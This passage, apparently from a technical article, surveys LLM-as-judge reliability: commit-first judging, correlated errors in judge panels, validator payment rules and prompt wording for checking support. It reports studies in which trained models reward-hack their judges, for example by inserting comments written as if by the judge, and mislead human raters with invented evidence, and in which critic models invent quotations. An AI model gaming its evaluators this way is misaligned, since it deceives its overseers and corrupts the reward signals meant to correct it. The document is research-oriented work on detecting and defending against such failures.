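The recompute prompt's false-accept rate of 71.9% is far above this bound, so the judge can't have been solving the problems independently and accepting only answers that matched its own. Zhou concludes that seeing the answer influenced, or anchored, the judge's own solution, and estimates that at least 1.2 bits of information passed from the answer to that solution. The estimate assumes that the judge followed the instruction to solve the problem. If it instead only rated the answer it saw, its false-accept rate would also exceed the bound.

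Besides having the judge commit first, the new method accepted only an exact match, whereas the recompute prompt had the judge give a score. The new method may also have let the judge reason at greater length. In the Gemma runs, the ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict, while the independent solver had 2,048 and could reason first. So part of the improvement may have come from the matching rule and the extra reasoning.

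In the programming test, the ordinary judge could use far more tokens, up to 12,288. Committing first lowered Qwen3-8B's gap from 38 points to 23 when it chose from 16 programs. This improvement is smaller, but the token limit is not the only difference between the tests, since a program also has no single correct text to match.

The method also worked as a training reward. In three training runs that rewarded the model based on the independent solver's verdict, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy at math stayed flat. The solver could answer 93% of the problems itself, compared with about 20% for the model it was judging, so a developer with such a judge could simply use its answers.

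### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Committing first can make things worse if the judge can't do the task. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 59 points to 64 in Zhou's programming test, because most of the model's own solutions were wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that models' accuracy as judges correlated strongly with how well they did the same tasks.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and Claude Sonnet 5 as the writer. Sonnet wrote 96 versions of a short Python program over 12 rounds, and the two best-scoring versions in each round served as the starting point for the next. Half of each version's score came from the judge and half from tests available to the search. Gozel counted how many programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

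One task was to merge ranges of numbers that touch or overlap. The ordinary judge gave high scores to 90 faulty programs in one run and 93 in another. The winning program merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for its perfect score. When Opus committed to its own solution before judging, no faulty programs got high scores in either run.

On a task about reading durations written as text, having Opus commit to a solution first raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus's solution accepted badly formed input. In one run, the search ended with programs that passed two thirds of the hidden tests, the same share as Opus's solution, but their average score was 0.99.

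Gozel recommends measuring beforehand how often the judge can solve the task, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. But this test is an imperfect guide. Opus solved the range-merging task in only one of three trial attempts, so the success there may have depended on which solution it committed to. The experiment also had only four tasks, and Sonnet solved two of them too easily to leave anything to exploit.

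Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel found 24 default prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks to which it could apply. None required the judge to commit to an answer first, and nine told it to work through the problem with the answer already in view, like Zhou's recompute prompt. A copied typo let Gozel trace all nine to a single prompt. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, so he has an interest in finding faults, but he has published the records needed to check his results.

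### A critic for a weaker judge

A developer may want to train a model that is better than any available judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward, to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition math. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve only about two thirds of the problems, so having it commit to an answer first would have guaranteed little.

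Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The model's tricks were cruder than those in Zhou's experiment. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which argued against each solution and earned more reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the original gap. The critic needed a limit of 150 words or fewer, because without one it won almost every time by writing at length. Even with the limit, some critics used bold text and capitals, and with an even weaker judge they invented quotations.

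In a blog post about the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Every set-up they tried without a critic led to reward hacking, though their experiments can't establish the claim for every judge.

### People as the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that human judges can be misled in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and another model is then trained to get high scores from it. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because this was close to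 how people checked the programs.

They then asked people to judge the answers that the models wrote before and after training, using 250 questions for each task. People had three minutes for a story question, with the story in front of them, and ten for a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

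| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. People put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the stories, spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the story model's arguments became more consistent, and its invented evidence became more convincing. One person accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

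ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique based on the study's code, found that the reward models in the story experiments received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward only what sounded right. The model being trained received so little of each story that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the excerpts didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

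The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the whole story. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full stories, accuracy no longer fell during training but stayed close to chance. Access to the text clearly mattered, but both models got it at the same time, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from giving it to the judge.

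Wen and colleagues replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read a long source. The critics think this makes the set-up too unusual to show what ordinary RLHF does. They didn't repeat the human study, and they would be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the programming result. Even on the critics' reading, the story experiments show what can happen when a developer trains a model against a judge that can't see the source.

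### Answering from the passages first

Zhou's study tests whether answers are correct, mostly in math, not whether retrieved text supports them. Its remedy could be adapted to judge support, though this is an inference from the math results that Zhou didn't test. The judge would answer the question from the passages before reading the model's answer, then accept that answer only if the two agree.

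A similar bound applies here. If the judge's own answer is supported by the passages, any answer with the same meaning is supported too. The judge can therefore accept an unsupported answer only when its own answer is also unsupported, so its false-accept rate can't exceed its error rate in answering from the passages. That error rate may be low, since finding an answer in a passage is usually easier than solving a hard problem. In the test on Mexican regulations, for example, recent models made almost no mistakes when they had the relevant text.

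However, the judge must answer from the passages. If it answers from memory, committing to an answer first will entrench its own belief and make it reject answers that follow the source. GPT-4o did something similar when it reasoned step by step about swapped reference answers. The bound would also be much looser for surprising sources, since even GPT-5.2 answered far less accurately from implausible passages.

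Matching is harder for ordinary answers than for whole numbers. A judge might write "30 days" after reading the shop's returns page. A strict match would correctly reject "60 days", and would also reject "30 days, with a receipt". But it would reject "30 days, with the refund going to your original payment method" too, although the page supports every word. A looser match that compared only the number of days would accept every answer that begins "30 days", including the one about sale items.

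Methods for checking summaries avoid some of this by asking about one detail at a time. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) compared the answers that a summary and its source gave to the same questions. *TRUE* (2022) describes a version in which a program writes questions about details in the generated text, and a model answers them from the source or reports that it has no answer. For the reply about receipts, the question might be "What does a customer need to bring?" The answer isn't on the returns page, so the receipt requirement would count as unsupported.

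The wording of such questions matters because "Does the customer need a receipt?" would reveal the detail before the judge answered. These methods were also developed to score finished summaries, so their results don't show how reliable they would be as a training reward, which a model could learn to exploit in other ways.

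## Why agreement among validators does not show support

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can ask several and accept an answer only when they agree. This helps if the judges make different mistakes, but extra judges add little if they make the same ones, as the panels in Zhou's math experiments tended to.

### When another judge adds information

Suppose three judges each accept half of the unsupported claims they read. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of those claims. If they all miss the same claims, all three will accept 50%, because the second and third judges catch nothing that the first missed.

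Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship for two judges. Let p₁ and p₂ be the judges' false-accept rates and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. Then:

share of bad claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept half of the bad claims, they will both accept 25% of them when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 35% when the correlation is 0.4.

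A developer can lower this share by choosing judges that are more accurate or less alike. Mixing models from different companies is meant to make the judges less alike, but it helped little when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models. They used simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. Pairs from different model families had less correlated mistakes than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

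Showing every judge the same evidence doesn't make their mistakes independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, so each judge had the text it needed. The mistakes of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

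effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges made independent mistakes, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of these shared mistakes may be defensible, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the items.

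Agreement is better evidence when the models solve a problem themselves and can go wrong in many different ways. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had models from different families each solve a problem without seeing the others' work, then used their most common answer to choose one of 12 candidate solutions. On 30 competition math problems, this method chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% when a single model scored the candidates. The models never all gave the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose ten options per question leave fewer possible wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single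 model's 90.5%.

A judge can only accept or reject a claim. If the claim is unsupported, the only possible mistake is to accept it, so the judges that are wrong always agree with each other.

### The same judges with and without a reference

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how often this happens when judges have no evidence. They took true claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and altered a number in 300 of them and a name in another 300. They first asked three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B) whether each claim was factually correct, without giving them a reference. They then gave the models a trusted reference and asked whether the claim was fully consistent with it.

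Zhou and Lin used two measures of shared mistakes:

- *Error correlation* shows whether judges miss the same false claims. Each judge gets a 1 for every false claim it accepts and a 0 for every one it rejects. The measure is the correlation between two judges' lists, averaged over the three pairs.
- *False-consensus lift* is the share of false claims that all the judges accept, divided by the share expected if their mistakes were independent. The expected share is the product of their individual false-accept rates.

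If three judges each miss half the errors, and their misses are independent, all three should miss 12.5% of the errors. Zhou and Lin found that, for altered numbers, the share missed by all the judges was 3.13 times what independence predicts, which in this example would be about 39%. The judges they tested missed fewer than half the errors, so their expected and observed shares were both lower.

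| | Altered numbers | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation without a reference | 0.402 | 0.368 |
| All three accept, expected if independent | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| All three accept, observed | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| False-consensus lift | 3.13 | 18.13 |
| All three accept with a trusted reference | 0% | 0% |

The correlations cover all 300 false claims of each kind. The other rows cover only the claims that GPT-4o could tell were false, which removes some that might have been too obscure for any judge. Without this filter, the judges unanimously accepted 19.3% of the claims with altered numbers and 3.0% of those with altered names.

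Lift can be high even when unanimous mistakes are rare. It was much higher for altered names than for altered numbers, even though the judges unanimously accepted far fewer of the names. The lift of 54.55 for altered attributes, a third kind of error, came from a single claim.

In one example, all three judges accepted the claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013. When given a reference with the correct date, July 12, all three rejected the claim.

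The fall to zero is a best case because each false claim differed from its reference in one obvious detail, and the question in the prompt changed along with the evidence. Zhou and Lin therefore also used 190 false claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from research papers. The judges unanimously accepted 10 of these without evidence and none when given the abstract of the relevant paper. Individual judges still accepted 2% to 6% with the abstract, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.312 to 0.108.

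### Checking every accepted claim

A common way to save money is to accept the verdict when cheap judges agree and send only the disagreements to a more careful check. This method never catches a mistake that all the judges make. Zhou and Lin compared it with other rules, using equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Rule | False accepted (numbers) | True accepted (numbers) | False accepted (names) | True accepted (names) |
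|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if at least two judges accept | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Accept only if all three accept | 20.1% | 27.3% | 3.5% | 39.4% |
| Check only split votes against the reference | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Check every majority acceptance | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Checking split votes against the reference recovered many true claims that one or two judges had wrongly rejected. But it left the same number of false accepts as requiring unanimity did, because all the judges had accepted the remaining false claims. Checking every majority acceptance removed those false accepts, but still lost the true claims that the blind majority had rejected, because this rule never checked them.

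JuryProbe tests whether a panel needs this rule. Using a sample of claims with known labels, it flags the panel if the error correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and randomly shuffling the mistakes rarely produces as many unanimous ones. If the panel is flagged, every claim accepted by a majority is checked against the reference. Otherwise, the panel's verdict stands. Zhou and Lin randomly split the claims ten times, and the test flagged the panel every time for both numbers and names. They stress that the improvement comes from checking the accepted claims, and the test only decides whether to do so.

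The rule required references for about half of the claims with numbers and 38% of those with names. This saves work when someone has to find each reference, which Zhou and Lin identify as the main burden. A retrieval system already has its passages, so it gains less from leaving claims unchecked.

### Imperfect references and additions they don't mention

Checking claims against retrieved sentences prevented most false accepts but caused many more rejections of true claims. Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted evidence for the SciFact claims with sentences found by BM25, a keyword search. With one sentence per claim, the search found relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims. Checking accepted claims against that sentence still reduced false accepts from 21.1% to 1.6%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 59.5% to 29.5%. With three sentences per claim, the figures were 2.1%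 and 32.6%. A judge of support would be right to reject a true claim if the search had missed its evidence.

Giving judges a reference can also make them more lenient. In a control experiment, Zhou and Lin added a self-contradictory statement, such as an impossible order of years, to each of 300 true claims. A majority of judges accepted 1.3% of the altered claims without the reference and 13.8% with it. The prompt defined "false" as contradicting the reference, so the judges accepted many additions that the reference neither supported nor contradicted.

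JuryProbe didn't flag the panel in this experiment, but Zhou and Lin warn that an unflagged panel isn't necessarily safe. Their thresholds don't guarantee an error rate, and a result can stop holding when the errors change. After the test cleared one panel on the self-contradictory claims, that panel accepted 42.9% of false claims whose numbers had been altered. They haven't established when agreement on naturally occurring claims is trustworthy, and they tested only short claims with a true-or-false verdict.

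Larger models didn't remove the problem. A panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemma-2-27B unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false SciFact claims without evidence, compared with 10 for the panel of smaller models. These are still modest open models, so today's strongest judges could do better.

### Paying validators to agree

Some networks pay many independent operators to run or train models, and pay validators to assess the results. The network rarely has a correct answer to check a validator's score against, so it may compare the score with other validators' scores.

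FLock, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, is a network for fine-tuning language models. Its validators score the models that participants submit, not individual answers. Each validator deposits tokens, called a stake, and the consensus is the average score weighted by stake. If s is a validator's stake and Δ the distance between its score and the consensus, its share of the payment for scoring a model is:

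share = e^(−λΔ) × s^α / (the sum of the same expression over all validators)

A higher λ makes the payment fall faster with distance from the consensus, and α sets how much the stake affects the payment. Cheng and colleagues call closeness to the consensus "accuracy", but the formula has no term for whether the consensus is right.

In PolyLink, a network for running models, validators score answers (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They use a small model that compares the prompt with the response and, at random intervals, a larger model that rates the response from 1 to 5. The larger model's prompt includes the input and output but has no separate place for evidence. A validator loses part of its stake if its score differs from the median by more than a set threshold.

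PolyLink's security argument assumes that fewer than a third of the validators are malicious, so honest scores keep the median close to the truth. But honest validators can all make the same mistake. In a test, PolyLink's larger judge caught 49 of 50 bad responses, so its scores are informative, but the test didn't measure whether retrieved text supported the answers.

In an invented example, five validators with equal stakes rate the answer "30 days, but sale items are final" from 1 to 5. Four judge how plausible it sounds and give it a 5. The fifth reads the shop's returns page, finds nothing about sale items and gives it a 2. The table shows the results of both networks' rules for these scores, using made-up settings.

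| | Each of the four | The validator who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 2 |
| Distance from the average, 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Payment from a pool of 100 tokens, FLock's formula with λ = 0.5 | 22.7 | 9.2 |
| Distance from the median, 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss from a stake of 100 tokens, PolyLink's rule with a threshold of 1 and a 10% penalty | 0 | 10 |

If the fifth validator had also given a 5, each validator would have received 20 tokens under FLock's formula. Checking the page therefore reduces that validator's reward by 10.8 tokens under one rule and 10 under the other, and it also takes time.

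Both rules reward a validator for predicting the other validators' scores, rather than for judging plausibility. If four validators had read the page and one hadn't, the one who hadn't would have lost money. But if most validators make a quick judgment of plausibility, doing the same may be the easiest way to predict their scores.

This argument is based on incentives, not on a measured failure of FLock or PolyLink. It applies less well to FLock, whose validators test whole models on questions with known answers and could agree because they are right.

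### Defenses that add evidence and defenses that only average

*Proof of quality* refers to systems in which evaluators score a model's outputs and the network combines their scores to set payments. It is an alternative to proving cryptographically that a model ran correctly, and it requires less computation. Researchers at the company DGrid AI have proposed several ways to make it more reliable and tested them in simulations with small models.

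*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that pays evaluators more for being closer to the consensus and less for costlier evaluations. A validator who runs a slow check against evidence could therefore lose pay both for disagreeing and for the expense of the check. In the paper's simulation, the slowest evaluator earned about 0.50 per job, while the other four earned about 0.90. The slowest evaluator was also the least reliable of the five, so its lower pay was deserved in that case.

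Replacing the average score with the median raised the consensus's correlation with a measure of quality, based on word overlap with a reference answer, from 0.581 to 0.748. The evaluators in this test had evidence because they compared each output with the reference answer, and the median limited the influence of the unreliable evaluator. But a median adds no evidence. In the invented example, it removes the influence of the one validator who read the page, raising the consensus from 4.4 to 5.

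The same paper tests trust weights, which reduce the influence of evaluators whose scores often differ from the consensus. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because the evaluators' own scores help set the consensus. They suggest adding occasional anchor tasks, where the network has better information about the right score.

A second paper, *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), directly tested whether agreement among evaluators indicates quality. More agreement went with worse answers to questions (a correlation of −0.553) and slightly better summaries (0.188). The negative correlation may partly reflect the choice of evaluators, since one tended to give good answers low scores and so disagreed most with the others on those answers. Removing agreement and another unreliable component from the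 combined score raised its correlation with quality from 0.513 to 0.760. Tian and colleagues conclude that robust averages and trust weights can't fully correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

In *PoQ-Judge*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small judges for live networks, where reference answers are generally unavailable. The judges score an output using only the query. The best judge's scores correlated with quality at 0.830 on questions but only 0.199 on summaries, for which word overlap is a poor measure. These judges reduce the compute needed for evaluation but add no evidence about the answer being scored.

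Anchor checks, which compare outputs with a reference answer, do add evidence. In one version, the network ran them in about 5% of rounds and used the results to adjust the weight of each component of the score. The weight on similarity to the reference rose to 4.7 times its initial value, and the weight on agreement fell to a quarter. Yet the average simulated reward for the operators running the models fell from 0.5326 to 0.5186. Tian and colleagues attribute this drop to rewards that still followed the consensus. A lower average isn't bad in itself, since poor answers may deserve lower rewards.

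Anchors would protect the validator who checks evidence only if they affected validators' pay as well as the weights. If only one round in twenty has an anchor, the validator must gain 19 times as much on that round as they lose on each of the others to break even. With the 10.8-token loss in the example, the gain would have to be about 205 tokens, twice the whole pool. A network that answers from retrieved passages could check far more rounds, because it already has text to compare with the answers.

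## Wording the judge's question so that it asks about support

If a developer tells a judge to "check whether this answer is accurate", the judge has to decide what to check it against, even when it has been given the passages. To ask about support, the developer has to specify what the judge should check the answer against, how much it may infer, and what it should do with a true claim that isn't stated in the passages.

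### A prompt for the shop's assistant

The shop could give its judge these instructions, along with the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the answer:

1. Use only the passages. Ignore anything else you know, and don't question whether the passages are right.
2. List every claim in the answer, including conditions and exceptions. Write each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Use the question only to work out what the answer means.
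3. Label a claim "supported" if the passages state it, or if it must be true given what they state.
4. Label a claim "contradicted" if it can't be true given what the passages state.
5. Label every other claim "not stated", even if you are sure it is true.
6. For each "supported" or "contradicted" label, copy the words in the passages that decide it. If you can't find any, use "not stated".
7. If a claim is about what the passages leave out, read all of them and label it without a quotation.
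8. If there are no passages, or none of them concerns the subject of the question, reply "no evidence".

A program then releases the answer only if every claim is supported.

The separate labels help whoever has to fix a rejected answer. A contradicted claim means the assistant misread the passage or ignored it. An unstated claim may be true, and the shop might only need to add a missing rule to its returns page. "No evidence" suggests that the search found the wrong page, such as one about delivery times, which can't support an answer about returns.

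Requiring the judge to copy the words in the source that decide its verdict makes it harder for the judge to accept a claim just because it sounds familiar, and it gives a person a quotation to check. But no quotation can prove that a page never mentions receipts, so claims about omissions need their own rule. One such claim was the assistant's false statement that its passages didn't give the cost of a second floor.

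Suppose the passage is again "We accept returns within 30 days. Refunds go to the original payment method." A judge that follows the instructions exactly would return these labels:

| Answer | Claim | Label | Words copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | The shop accepts returns for 30 days | Supported | "within 30 days" |
| "60 days" | The shop accepts returns for 60 days | Contradicted | "within 30 days" |
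| "30 days, but sale items are final" | The shop accepts returns for 30 days | Supported | "within 30 days" |
| | The shop doesn't take back sale items | Not stated | None |
| "30 days, with a receipt" | The shop accepts returns for 30 days | Supported | "within 30 days" |
| | Customers need a receipt | Not stated | None |
| "The page doesn't mention receipts" | The page doesn't mention receipts | Supported | None needed |

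The label for the claim about sale items is debatable, because a judge could read "We accept returns" as covering everything in the shop and call the claim contradicted. The program would reject the answer with either label.

### Published wordings that change the verdict

Researchers define support differently. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) use a judge to check facts that an AI assistant is about to store about a user. The judge may accept a fact that the user's material states, or one that an ordinary reader would infer from several signals that agree. It must reject a claim that is "merely plausible", with no specific evidence behind it.

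The judge must also reject a claim that is far more certain than its evidence. If the shop's page said "Refunds can arrive in as little as a day", the answer "Your refund will arrive tomorrow" would fail. Owolabi and colleagues use only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". With a separate label for overstated claims, the developer would know that a small correction is enough.

In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow less inference. They train a small model to turn documents into a database of facts, and a judge checks each fact against its document. The judge may accept a paraphrase or a strictly logical inference from the text, but it must label a fact hallucinated if only outside knowledge shows it to be true.

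The two standards differ on ordinary answers. Suppose a customer bought a coat on March 1 and the assistant replies, "You have until March 31." Most readers would accept the date, but it doesn't strictly follow, because the passage doesn't say whether the 30 days start when the customer pays or when the coat arrives. A judge using the prompt above would reject it too, which may be stricter than the shop wants.

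Other wordings allow much more unsupported content. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether judges favor their own answers, has a one-line definition of faithfulness that rules out "adding unrelated information". Receipts are related to returns, so the definition, read literally, allows the assistant to add the receipt rule.

In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) test models that answer questions about audio recordings. When a question is about facts beyond the recording, they let the judge search the web and tell it that its own knowledge "counts as well". The judge also accepts general knowledge if the answer presents it as typical. These rules suit their purpose of catching invented facts about the world, but that is different from checking whether a given text supports the answer.

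The next table applies each wording literally to three claims about the shop. No judge model produced these verdicts.

| Wording | "You need a receipt" | "Shops usually ask for a receipt" | "You have until March 31" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noonan and colleagues: strict logic from the text | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Owolabi and colleagues: what an ordinary reader would infer | Reject | Reject | Probably accept |
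| Spiliopoulou and colleagues: nothing unrelated | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Soi and colleagues: own knowledge and web search count | Accept if the judge thinks it true | Accept | Accept if the judge thinks it true |

All of these researchers call what they measure faithfulness or groundedness, but rates from the four wordings aren't comparable.

### Counting supported claims

Once the judge has labeled the claims, the developer needs a rule for turning the labels into a verdict on the whole answer. A common choice is the faithfulness score:

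faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a customer asks whether the shop takes back sale items, and the assistant replies, "We accept returns. You have 30 days. Refunds go to your original payment method. Sale items are final." The passage supports every claim except the last, so the score is 0.75. But the last claim is the only one that answers the question. An answer that got everything important right and added one unsupported remark about the color of the returns desk could also score 0.75.

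Padding an unsupported claim with supported sentences raises the answer's score. "Sale items are final" scores 0 by itself, 0.75 with three supported sentences around it and 0.9 with nine. With a pass mark of 0.8, an answer with four supported sentences around the claim would pass. A model trained on this score could learn to add such padding.

An average can also hide a category of claims that are supported less often. Owolabi and colleagues' judge found support for 92.2% of 4,715 facts about 100 invented users. The figure was 77.9% for facts about what the users valued or believed and 96.2% for the rest.

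The alternative is to fail an answer for any unsupported claim, as Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to do. Soi and colleagues likewise had annotators look for unsupported details even when the main answer was correct. Under this rule, the answer about sale items fails no matter how much padding it contains.

The strict rule wrongly rejects long answers more often than short ones, though. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. It will reject 1 − 0.95^4, or 19%, of fully supported answers with four claims, and 40% of those with ten. The rule also gives an unsupported stray remark the same weight as a wrong answer to the customer's question.

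Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, keep the average but add a separate check on the most important part. They train models to choose between options, such as investments, when some of the information is manipulative. D is 1 if the model makes the right choice and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the average support for its stated reasons. With their default setting:

reward = −1 + 1.5D + 0.5F

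A right choice with unsupported reasons earns 0.5, and a wrong choice with fully supported reasons earns −0.5. Huang and colleagues point out that F scores each reason separately, so it can't show whether the reasons together justify the choice. The shop has no list of right answers to use for D, but it could require support for the claim that answers the customer's question and apply the score to the rest.

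An answer like "Please ask in the store" makes no claim about the policy, so its score is zero divided by zero and the developer must decide how to treat it. Noonan and colleagues label failures to answer separately. Soi and colleagues count an admission of uncertainty as grounded. That is fair to a cautious model, but it lets a model score well by declining to answer. Qwen2.5-Omni, which had the lowest hallucination rate in their tests, declined about three quarters of the factual questions that went with speech and everyday sounds.

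### How splitting changes the score

The faithfulness score also depends on how finely the judge splits the answer. If the judge splits "30 days, refunded to your original payment method, but sale items are final" into three claims, the answer scores 2/3, or 0.67. The judge could instead list five: the shop accepts returns, the period is 30 days, the shop gives refunds, they go to the original payment method, and sale items are final. The same answer would then score 4/5, or 0.80.

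A split can also count one detail several times. Noonan and colleagues' instructions for extracting facts include a sentence about a campaign that Napoleon led in 1796. They turn it into three overlapping facts, each of which includes the year. If the year were wrong, all three would fail and the sentence would score 0. With the year in only one of four separate facts, it would score 0.75. (They wrote these instructions to fill a database, so the repetition matters less there.)

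The strict rule avoids this problem, because one unsupported detail fails the answer no matter how many claims contain it. But no rule helps if the judge leaves out a detail when splitting the answer into claims. If the assistant writes "You can return it within 30 days if you have a receipt", a judge might list only "You can return it within 30 days" and accept the answer without checking the receipt condition.

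Leaving the sentence whole may not help. A shop that accepts every return within 30 days does accept returns from customers with receipts, so a very literal judge could call the sentence supported. But a customer will read "if" as "only if". The prompt above therefore asks for conditions as separate claims, so that the judge checks the source for "Customers need a receipt".

Pronouns cause a similar loss. "It goes to your original payment method" means nothing once the judge has separated it from the sentence about refunds. Noonan and colleagues tell the model to use full names when it extracts facts, and their judge flags any facts that still contain unclear references, such as "He founded the company". Replacing the prompted judge with an entailment model doesn't remove the difficulty. Cherif (2026) notes in *HalluScan* that such models depend on well-split claims and good retrieval.

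### What each part of a prompt adds

Soi and colleagues measured how much the parts of a prompt contribute. MISHAP-Bench has 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds. Many of the questions, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell, contain a false premise. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a written description of each clip because it can't hear the audio, so its task resembles checking an answer against a passage.

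Seven researchers labeled 1,000 answers as grounded or hallucinated. Soi and colleagues then built up the judge's prompt in steps and measured how closely its verdicts matched these labels:

1. They added a rubric for each question, which brought the largest improvement.
2. They added six labeled examples, three grounded and three hallucinated, which helped further.
3. They let the judge search the web, which made little difference.
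4. They refined the instructions, which brought another clear improvement.

Each rubric defines what would make an answer to its question hallucinated and what would make it grounded. Soi and colleagues give the example of a question about violin technique in a recording of a solo piano. A rubric that required the answer to point out that there is no violin would wrongly fail "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", so they would broaden it to allow such replies. For the returns question, a rubric might fail any answer that adds a condition or exception to the 30 days, and pass one that states that the page doesn't cover sale items.

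The order of the steps may have affected these results, since the rubric came first and had the most room to help. The judge could search the web only when a question was factual, so any benefit from searching would look smaller in the overall figure.

With the complete prompt, the judge gave the same verdict as people on 90.1% of the answers, 4.2 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with each other. The 90.1% is probably somewhat too high, because Soi and colleagues revised the rubrics and instructions after studying the judge's disagreements with people on the same answers. Annotators could also see a rubric while labeling, so the rubric may have raised the judge's agreement with them partly because both had access to it.

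Soi and colleagues also tried three versions of the rubrics and three of the instructions. Agreement ranged from 86.4% to 90.1% across the rubrics and from 87.3% to 90.1% across the instructions.

Asking whether answers were correct made a bigger difference. The original scoring methods for two older audio benchmarks did this, and they reported much more hallucination than human annotators did. They could mark a model as hallucinating when it had only admitted uncertainty or given an incomplete answer. Soi and colleagues' judge came close to the human figures on both benchmarks.

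### Rephrasing the same question

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judging prompts with the same meaning produce the same verdicts. They wrote four paraphrases of each prompt, had people check that the task was the same, and measured how consistently each of five models scored the same answers under all five wordings.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when the models judged answers five times with an unchanged prompt, and 0.80 when human annotators worked from the different wordings.

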